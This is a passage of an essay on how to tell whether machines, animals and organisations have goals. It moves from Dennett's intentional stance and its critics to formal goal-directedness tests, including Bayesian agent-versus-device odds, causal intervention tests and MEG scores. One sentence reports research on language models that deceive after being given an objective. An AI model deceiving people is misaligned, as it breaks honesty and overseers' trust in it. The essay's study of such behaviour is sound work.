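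The ordinary thermostat seems to fail this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does, and lightning seems to fail because one set of physical laws covers it. Dennett's enriched thermostat would pass, because it can detect cold through a thermometer, an eye or an ear, and respond by lighting the boiler, ordering fuel or sealing a draught. The common feature of these episodes is that they keep the room warm. The Go program is harder to classify. A single procedure produces all its moves, but the shortest useful account of that procedure is that it picks moves that are likely to win, which is already close to an intentional description.

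### Martians and real patterns

Robert Nozick objected that some beings might not need the intentional stance to predict us. Martians, for example, might predict all human behaviour from physics, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat from its circuit. If having beliefs just means being predictable from the intentional stance, it seems that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers less clever than these Martians.

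Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real regularities. They might predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares in General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

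Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what kind of fact this is. He prints frames with ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and adds different amounts of random noise. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Drawing on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, Dennett says that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than this full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

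A short calculation shows how noise destroys a pattern. Suppose chance flips each dot from black to white or back with probability p. The receiver needs a short description of the bars, and then on average about 900 × H(p) bits to learn which dots are exceptions, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

When p is 1 per cent, encoding the exceptions takes about 73 bits, so describing the bars saves most of the 900-bit message. At 25 per cent, it takes about 730 bits, and the saving is small. At 50 per cent, it takes all 900 bits, and there is no pattern left to find.

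Dennett then turns to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, so anybody can predict its future perfectly, given enough time. Yet some groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle someone could combine such groups into a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a version that can also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells.

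Someone who realises that this vast arrangement is playing chess can predict what it will do by looking for a good move. Otherwise, they would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Like the Martians, we know the physics of the Game of Life completely, and we can still discover that the arrangement is playing chess.

The standard theory of action requires beliefs and desires to cause what an agent does, and Dennett also argues that they can do this even if they are only patterns. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by alters the crowd far more than changing the typeface does. He holds that causal power requires only this kind of dependence, which an experimenter can test.

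The reply to Nozick shows that intentional patterns do not depend on who is looking, but not that every system with such a pattern is best described by it. For the thermostat, "close the circuit below 19.5 °C and open it above 20.5 °C" is as short as any talk of wanting and more exact. But when a Go program's learned strategy is spread over millions of numbers, no design-level description that a person could use works nearly as well as "it is trying to win". A fair test therefore compares the intentional description with the best available description of the design, as well as with a full list of the physical facts.

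Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her about equally well over the years, each treating his own failures as noise. They may disagree about what she will order for dinner, or even about whether she will take her own life. Dennett thinks there could be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. For machines, this would mean that the question "what is its real goal?" sometimes has no answer. But we can often run a machine again in altered conditions, which we can't do with Ella. While the exit stayed in the top right-hand corner of the maze, "it wants the exit" and "it wants the corner" predicted the maze program equally well, and moving the exit showed which description was better.

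### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that behaves exactly as it should but does almost no internal processing. He uses it against the view that being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is enough for intelligence, but the example also threatens Dennett's view. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When she types another, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way for each new sentence.

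We could predict this machine very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha. But Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also argues that the same method could in principle produce all of a robot's behaviour, since sense organs that register only finitely many differences can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time.

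Block claims only that behaviour produced in certain ways does not count as intelligent. He would still count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were quite unlike ours, and he thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

*True Believers* suggests a reply. Dennett points out that small increases in what a system can respond to tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a program soon becomes too much for the largest computer. If the interrogator makes only ten remarks, each chosen from a thousand possibilities, the programmers need replies for 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations, which is too many to store. Any real system that responds well to such a variety of situations must have some compact and general way of representing them, so its success is good evidence about its internal workings.

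This reply is strong for people and perhaps for very general machines, but it is weak for systems with a narrow domain, where a look-up table can be practical. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, and a child could play it perfectly from a printed list. Chess programmers have computed tables that give perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that uses such a table presses towards checkmate, avoids every trap and wins whenever it can. The intentional stance predicts its moves extremely well, yet the program doesn't compare plans or work anything out while it plays, because other programs did that work beforehand.

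So Block is right that predictability doesn't guarantee anything about a system's internal workings, and narrow systems provide real examples. Two programs can play the same endgame identically while one searches for a good move and the other looks up a stored one. Someone who thinks that agency requires relating means to ends would have to examine how the programs work to tell them apart.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

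John Searle raised a different objection, which adding the right kind of processing would not answer. He distinguished states that are really about something from states that we only describe as if they were. We say that a dry lawn is thirsty, but this is "as-if" intentionality, and no one thinks the lawn desires water as a person does. Searle thought the same was true of talk about what thermostats and computers believe. He argued that if usefulness were enough, everything would have a mind, because we can also describe water flowing downhill as trying to reach the bottom.

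Dennett can answer the point about water as he answered the one about the lectern, by replying that we gain little or no predictive power from saying the water is trying. But Searle would make the same complaint about a robot that we could predict only from the intentional stance, because he held that a genuine belief or desire has to be a state that could at least in principle become conscious. Dennett's notion deliberately leaves consciousness out. The two therefore disagree about whether a system's having goals is a further fact beyond how it behaves and how its parts work.

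Searle's distinction makes the standard cases harder to sort. If only a system that could be conscious can have a goal, we cannot say whether a bacterium or an insect has one until we know whether it could be conscious, and a corporation presumably has no goals apart from its members'. Researchers study how wasps hunt or how companies set prices without first answering that question. They could accept Searle's view and say that they only ever needed as-if goals. The intentional stance would then be a good method, but it would no longer settle which systems are agents.

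### Two triangles and a disc

People take up the intentional stance whether or not it is warranted. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Most of the others wrote about characters who chased, fought and hid from each other.

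Block gives a similar case from computing. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so if someone types that her father is afraid of everybody, it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. If it finds no keyword, it may go back to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

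These reactions are evidence about people, but Dennett's criterion is whether the resulting predictions come true, not how readily we see an agent. He compares the stance with astrology, whose followers also see an elaborate pattern in events. He remarks that people have got rich only by selling that pattern to others, never by betting on it.

The film shows that we have to choose carefully which predictions to test. Someone who thinks the big triangle is chasing the small one might predict the next few seconds quite well, because Heider and Simmel moved the shapes to look like a chase. But the triangle would not go round a new obstacle drawn in its path. The attribution works only for the film as they made it, and the goals behind the pattern are theirs. A user who expects Weizenbaum's program to care about her boyfriend will predict some of its questions, but someone using a list of its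 key words will predict more.

Dennett's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggests a better test. Skinner put animals in boxes where pressing a bar was almost the only useful thing they could do, then described their behavior as trained bodily movements. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press the bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch farther away, a law about movements predicts that the mouse will jab at the air after its fourth step, while the intentional stance predicts that it will take a fifth. The two descriptions give the same predictions in the original box, so only changing the box can show which one predicts better.

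A fixed routine and the pursuit of a goal can look alike when we have watched a system only in its usual domain and nothing there has changed. Attributing agency to the system is warranted when it lets us predict what the system will do after a change that its routine doesn't cover, and when no equally simple account of its design lets us predict this just as well.

### Agency to an extent

Recent writers on AI often adopt the stance because it lets them discuss a system's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. Some have turned it into a Bayesian comparison of hypotheses, and the philosopher Leonard Dung uses it for the first of several dimensions along which he measures agency. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, makes it part of a definition. He proposes three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person, which are agency, an understanding of other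 minds and self-awareness. The first comes in degrees. An AI system has agency to the extent that:

- attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to it gives us a useful description
- it pursues coherent goals and reliably adjusts what it does to reach them, in many general environments.

Ward holds that we may call systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. He uses "as if" to avoid large philosophical claims. Searle could accept this wording and still deny that any such system is really an agent.

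Ward applies the condition to two kinds of system that fall short in opposite ways. A program trained by reward to play chess or Go may adapt well to achieve its goal on the board but be unable to act coherently anywhere else. A language model can handle a very wide range of tasks but, according to 2024 work that Ward cites, may change its answer because of irrelevant details in the wording of a request. Ward is more inclined to ascribe agency to a system that is both general and coherent, partly because robust adaptation suggests that the system has learned what causes what in its environment.

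Ward regards the two halves of the condition as essentially equivalent, but his example of the chess program suggests that they are not. Dennett introduced the stance for this case, and describing the program in terms of beliefs and goals is about as useful as such descriptions get. The program therefore has a good deal of agency by the first half of the condition but very little by the second, because it adapts to nothing beyond the board.

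The two halves fit together only if "useful" means useful across many kinds of situation, which is one way to read Dennett's "voluminously". On that reading, the condition makes breadth part of agency. We could also say that the chess program is fully an agent within its small domain, and treat breadth as a separate matter. Predictive success can't decide between these descriptions, because both lead us to expect the same moves.

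The stance also poses a practical difficulty, because we need some idea of what a system is likely to want before we can use it. For a chess program, we can get this from the rules of chess. For creatures on an unknown planet, Dennett relied on natural selection, since we could expect them to seek whatever helps them survive and reproduce. For a trained AI system, the obvious substitute is the reward its developers used, but as Ward notes, the system may not adopt that reward as its goal. We then have to infer the goal from the same behaviour we wanted it to predict, and we need some way to tell whether we have discovered a real goal or made up a story to fit the behaviour, as with the lectern.

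## Formal tests for goal-directed behaviour

Dennett's criterion compares describing a system by its goals with describing it by its mechanism, but he gave no procedure for deciding which description is better. AI researchers have proposed several procedures since 2018. All of them require someone to choose in advance, for example, which possible goals to consider or which variables to measure, and that choice can change whether a system counts as goal-directed.

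### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to compare two families of explanations for a record of what a system observed and did at each step. A device is a rule that goes directly from past observations and actions to the next action. An agent has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and apart from occasional errors it takes the action that leads to the best score. Each family starts with a probability of one half. The observer calculates how probable the recorded actions are under each family, averaging over its members, and the ratio of the two results gives the odds that the system is an agent.

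Because of the averaging, a family that contains many different rules gains little when one of them happens to fit. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why it takes that path. The thermostat is a borderline case because its descriptions as an agent and as a mechanism are about equally short. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a high level, is better described as an agent even when it picks its moves without searching ahead, because its goal is much shorter to state than its mechanism.

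Orseau and colleagues tried out the calculation on a triangle in a grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have only the goal of reaching one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different rules. The researchers chose the triangle's paths themselves, so any goals behind the movements were theirs, as with the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

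| Path | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls, turning at each one | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would not have got there. Neither family predicted the random path as well as guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have. The "device" label therefore means only that the agent family predicted this path slightly worse than the device family did, not that anyone has found a mechanism behind it.

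On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds favour "device" by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that falls over time, the odds for the same path favoured "agent" by about 700 trillion to 1. The result reversed only because the observer's assumption about what an agent may do had changed.

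One could try to avoid such choices by letting the devices include every rule that a computer could follow, with shorter programs more probable, but then the agent family's advantage could never exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch. One of these programs is a general planner that accepts a goal as input, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Almost everything might then look like an agent, because the time their agents spend planning is not penalised, so they propose giving agents a handicap to compensate. We cannot determine from observing the system how large the handicap should be.

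### One robot in two rooms

An invented example with simpler numbers shows how much a test's result can depend on where we test the system. A robot makes eight moves in a room, each in one of four directions. The room contains sixteen lamps of different colours, and we initially consider each lamp equally likely to be the robot's goal. On the agent hypothesis, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.9 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/30. On the device hypothesis, the robot moves at random, with probability 1/4 for each direction.

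All eight moves take the robot towards the red lamp, and no other lamp fits nearly as well. The probability of these moves is:

- agent: 1/16 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.0269
- device: (1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.0000153

The odds favour "agent" by about 1,760 to 1.

We then put the robot in a second room with the same sixteen lamps, and only two of its eight moves go towards the red one. If we carry the goal over from the first room, the probabilities are:

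- agent: 0.9² × (1/30)⁶ ≈ 0.0000000011
- device: (1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.0000153

Now the odds favour "device" by about 13,700 to 1. (We don't apply the factor of 1/16 again because we have already accounted for picking out the red lamp.) Someone who had tested the robot only in the first room would have been confident that it was an agent, but pooling the two rooms gives odds of 13,700 to 1,760, or about 8 to 1, in favour of "device".

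Neither hypothesis describes this robot well. With four directions, random movement produces on average two moves in eight towards the red lamp, so there is no sign of the goal in the second room. A third hypothesis is that the robot pursues the red lamp in the first room and moves at random in the second. The evidence favours it over "device in both rooms" by about 1,760 to 1 and over "agent in both rooms" by about 13,700 to 1. Even if we had initially thought it a hundred times less likely than either, it would now be the most probable of the three. This hypothesis describes an agent with a limited domain, and we cannot reach it if we allow only "agent" and "device" as answers.

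The pooled verdict is also sensitive to the assumed error rate and to how long we leave the robot in each room. We reached it by assuming an agent that rarely errs, but the robot went towards the red lamp in ten of its sixteen moves. If we average over all possible error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, the pooled odds favour "agent" by nearly 3 to 1. The verdict in the first room stays the same, at about 455 to 1. On the original assumptions, eight more moves towards the red lamp in the first room would have changed the pooled odds from 8 to 1 for "device" to about 3,600 to 1 for "agent".

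We still don't know why the robot does so badly in the second room. Perhaps it cannot see the lamps there, or perhaps it was following a fixed route in the first room that happened to end at the red lamp. To find out, we have to change something and see what the robot does.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what the system observes.

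The Bayesian test faces two objections. The first is that if a system makes only a single choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description. The second is that a record of what a system did cannot distinguish an agent from a lucky accident. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. In contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

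The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter can swap these probabilities either by putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten, or instead by making the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned of either change will start going left.

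The test needs a series of such experiments as its input, and it runs as follows:

1. The experimenter lists the variables, which here are the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, meaning the rule by which it depends on the others. The mechanism behind the move is the mouse's policy.
2. She changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and records whether its policy changes.
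3. She makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means.
4. She removes all the effects of the mouse's move. If its policy no longer responds to where the cheese is, then it had been responding for the sake of what the move would bring about.

The result is a diagram that marks each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every change.

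A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a program trained by reward generally fails the test once training ends and its policy is frozen, but that the training process passes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

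This gives some support to the view that a machine's goals belong to its makers, but it also has the odd consequence that a single bacterium would be no more of an agent than a thermostat, despite its metabolism. If we reversed the connection between a bacterium's receptors and its flagella, it would presumably keep swimming away from sugar until it starved, though its descendants might evolve a remedy.

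The test also gives wrong results when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot work together towards a shared goal, it classifies all their decisions as those of one agent. It also misses an agent that can affect its goal only through how another agent reacts to its policy.

The test is also difficult to apply because the experimenter has to decide what counts as a mechanism. Suppose our robot has a warning light that comes on when someone reverses its wheels, and a fixed program that tells it to steer the other way when the light is on. If we treat the light as an observation, the robot's policy has not changed, so the robot has not adapted. If we leave the light out of the model and treat the state of the wheels as a mechanism, the policy does change, and the robot passes the test. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that this problem arises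 even for the mouse. Essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the test identifies an agent only in the version that has them.

Some more recent work uses interventions to test for something weaker than goal pursuit. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines agency as a system's capacity to affect what it observes, relative to one channel of observation. Its control condition replaces the system's actions with noise that has the same average, spread and rhythm but no connection to the system's internal state. A second test hides the actions, which still affect the world, from the part of the system that predicts its observations, and checks that the predictions get worse. These tests could help establish that a system is the source of a change. But a system might pass them without trying to bring anything about, so they address only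 part of what Kenton and colleagues were looking for.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes or no. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, developed it with colleagues after that paper. It is based on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing to a system if it helps us predict what the system does.

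The inputs are a policy, an environment in which we can try out other policies, and a utility function that might describe the system's goal. The method then needs a prediction of how something with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be unfair to clumsy agents, so for every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

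P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting β gives to the system's real choices, minus the log probability from guessing at random.

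Suppose a mouse choosing between two directions goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

Multiplying every utility by the same number does not change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, though they mention that one could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

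We can apply the same measure to the invented robot if we treat each move as a separate choice between one good direction and three equally bad ones. In the first room it scores 11.1, the maximum for eight moves. In the second room it scores 0, because it does no better than chance. Over both rooms it scores 5.0 out of a possible 22.2. But a robot that made five moves in eight towards the red lamp in each room would also score 5.0. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a robot that pursues its goal almost perfectly in one room from one that pursues it clumsily in both. Even with a graded measure, we still have to report results for each domain separately.

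The 2024 experiments used a small grid of four rows and ten columns, where wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. As the researchers mixed more random moves into a good policy, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. They then made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to two. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4, even though the policy was optimal both times, because success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal when many policies would succeed.

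But when the researchers let the calculation search for the best-fitting utility function, the score hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 32.1. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal predicts its moves better than the goal they had set. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the calculation to identify a system's goal, because the goal that best predicts the system's moves is one that nobody gave it.

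MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, so they have to choose target variables that exclude those actions. If they leave out the variable that the system pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. The calculation may also be impossible in practice for large problems.

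In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think the problem is more fundamental. They imagine putting the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way as any to pursue cheese. MEG gives every mouse a score of zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard say that zero is also the highest score available, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is indifferent to it.

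They are right about the score, but MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Scheffler's cat, crouching at an empty mousehole, would also score zero for catching a mouse. We can learn more by watching her where there are mice. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat a score from one environment as a measure of what the cat wants. A 2025 test of language models that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss makes a similar distinction by first measuring what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities.

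Their example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese is harder to answer. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An automated car in traffic constantly faces the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard propose to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, without scoring it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic about behavioural tests, and want researchers to build environments that isolate the differences between possible decision strategies.

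A system's goal may also be hard to identify from its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, because different weights can serve the same goal. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two artificial sorting tasks, but the result does show that access to the internals is not enough unless we know what to look for.

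### Many goals for the same behaviour

All of these methods have to deal with the fact that every behaviour fits more than one goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with anything a system does, because it makes every action optimal. At the other extreme, we can invent a goal to match the behaviour exactly, as we did when we gave the lectern the goal of staying where it is.

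The Bayesian method guards against invented goals. Suppose someone claims that our robot's goal in the first room was to make exactly those eight moves in that order. There are 4⁸, or 65,536, goals of this form. If they are all equally likely, the one that fits starts with a probability of 1/65,536, which is also the probability of making those eight moves at random. So even if the robot could not make an error, this goal would explain its behaviour no better than chance. The red lamp is a better explanation because it is one of only sixteen goals and still accounts for all eight moves.

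This works because we began with a short list of lamps. Someone who began with a different list could get a different answer, and a general preference for simple goals does not solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that such a preference can't separate what a system wants from how well it pursues it. A robot that always moves towards the red lamp may want to reach it and be good at choosing moves, or it may want to stay away from the lamp and reliably choose the worst move. We reject the second explanation because we already assume that agents are at least roughly competent.

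Systems with different aims can also succeed equally well. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) cites work on agents that try to keep as many actions and situations open as they can. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, though their behaviour is much more varied. The paper concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent, and proposes a measure of information processing as a further necessary condition. In this case, though, the variety is itself a difference in behaviour, which an observer would miss only by recording the final scores and not the individual moves.

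Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look beyond predictive success. They ask whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about parts of the world it cannot see, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and a stated goal. A machine that looked up its moves in a table would have little inside it to interpret as changing beliefs. But consistency is a weak requirement when the goal is trivial. If every outcome has zero utility, for example, every action is optimal. The test is therefore informative only if we have some reason to consider a particular goal.

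Interventions help most, as moving the exit did with the maze program. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal keeps predicting a system's behaviour when conditions change, whereas a spurious goal predicts it only in the original conditions. But an experimenter can tell two goals apart only if they would lead to different actions in a situation she can test. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would accept the protein alone. An experimenter can answer only one such question with each experiment.

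Some goals cannot be told apart even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system must appear at least as directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. For example, if a company can affect next year's profits only through what its customers think of it this year, its behaviour will give at least as much evidence that it cares about its reputation as that it cares about profit. This result is useful in practice because it means we can find evidence that a system has a goal without looking far into the future, though we may never learn which of the goals along the way it values for its own sake.

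We cannot always tell whether a goal is the system's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about language models that deceive after researchers give them an objective, because that objective already explains everything they do.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue from difficulties like these that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, a set of choices that the system itself does not dictate. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that each depends on such a choice.

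- **Individuality.** We have to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that when a person uses a stick, we may count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables we include. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something in a sense, but the energy came from the ball.
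- **Goals.** We need a principle for ruling out meaningless goals. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C has that as its goal, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation.** We have to decide which changes count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense, but the policy itself never changes.

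The two sides in the debate about thermostats agree about everything a thermostat does, and much of their disagreement comes from how they define "adapt". A thermostat adapts under Wiener's definition because it responds to the temperature, but not under the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, because it would not revise its rule if the heater began to cool the room.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no mathematical definition of a frame or proof of their claim. They describe the choices between frames as arbitrary and leave open how to make them. If all choices were equally good, calling something an agent would tell us about the speaker and hardly anything about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this view when they say that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework someone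 uses to model it.

But a relation can still be real. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but she is still moving. Once we choose the track as the reference, her speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we choose the lamps, the rooms and the error rate, it is a fact that the robot's moves in the first room favour "agent" by 1,760 to 1. Physicists also have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames, but nobody has produced such rules for agency.

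Some choices are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues note that if we leave the cheese out of the model, their test will label the mouse's position as its goal. This account is worse than one that includes the cheese, because it is incomplete and will fail as soon as someone moves the cheese. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain, which would bring back Dennett's standard.

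In other cases, two frames are equally good. Some learning programs contain one part that chooses actions and another that advises it by estimating the reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model, also accurate, contains one. Similarly, we can describe a corporation as a single agent or as several departments with aims of their own.

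*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a real agent must fix its own boundary and its own goals. It relies on the same regress of observers as Barandiaran and colleagues did. This is not a serious objection to Abel and colleagues, because their claim is about measuring agency, not about observers bringing agents into existence. A mountain likewise exists before a surveyor chooses the zero level she needs to state its height.

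Abel and colleagues mostly claim that, for many systems, at least two frames give different verdicts on agency. Systems can still differ greatly in how much their status depends on the frame. An adult human counts as an agent in almost any frame that someone would have a reason to use, and a rock counts as one only in contrived frames. A thermostat, a frozen Go program and a bacterium are in between, because their status changes between reasonable frames, such as those that include or exclude the process that created them. Choosing a frame includes choosing a domain, so "the robot is an agent" is incomplete without one, just as "the passenger is moving at five kilometres an hour" is incomplete without a reference point. "The robot pursues the red lamp in the first room" is a complete claim that we can test.

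## Inner states: representing, wanting and learning

An observer who sees only a robot's movements needs a list of possible goals before she can test any of them. If she can also look inside the robot, she can check whether any of its states function as beliefs and desires, which the standard theory of action requires. On a functional account, a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever the system is made of. For example, the belief that it is raining is the state that rain on the window usually causes, and that usually makes a person take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. A machine state with similar causes and effects would be the same belief.

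### Three conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a well-known account of this kind in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They count a system as an agent if it has:

- representational states, which register how things are around it
- motivational states, which set how things are to be
- the capacity to work with both, so that it acts on its surroundings when they don't match what its motivational states require.

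*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit take these conditions to be necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. On their view, a system that meets them is an agent even if it lacks metabolism, language or consciousness.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the idea with a robot that stands objects upright on a table, similar to the one with the bucket. Suppose a bottle is lying on its side. The robot's receptors scan the table, and their state changes to fit the bottle's position. The robot then rolls to the bottle, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting to its size and shape. It can fail by misjudging where the bottle is in odd lighting, or by knocking a glass near the edge to the floor even after registering it correctly.

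AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, also meets the conditions. Its record of the board changes with every move, and it has learned which moves tend to lead to victory from which positions. It uses this information to select moves that make winning likely, and we can identify its motivational state from that use. When its opponent threatens a group of stones, it responds in whatever way serves the goal of winning. So it is an agent with a single goal and a domain of one game.

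A corporation's representational states might be its accounts and sales forecasts, and its motivational states might include a profit target that the board has adopted. If the forecast falls short of the target, the corporation's procedures may lead it to cut prices. Pettit contrasts corporations with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. We can only guess what such helpful individuals would have come up with. A corporation has procedures for making plans in many situations, and they keep working as staff come and go.

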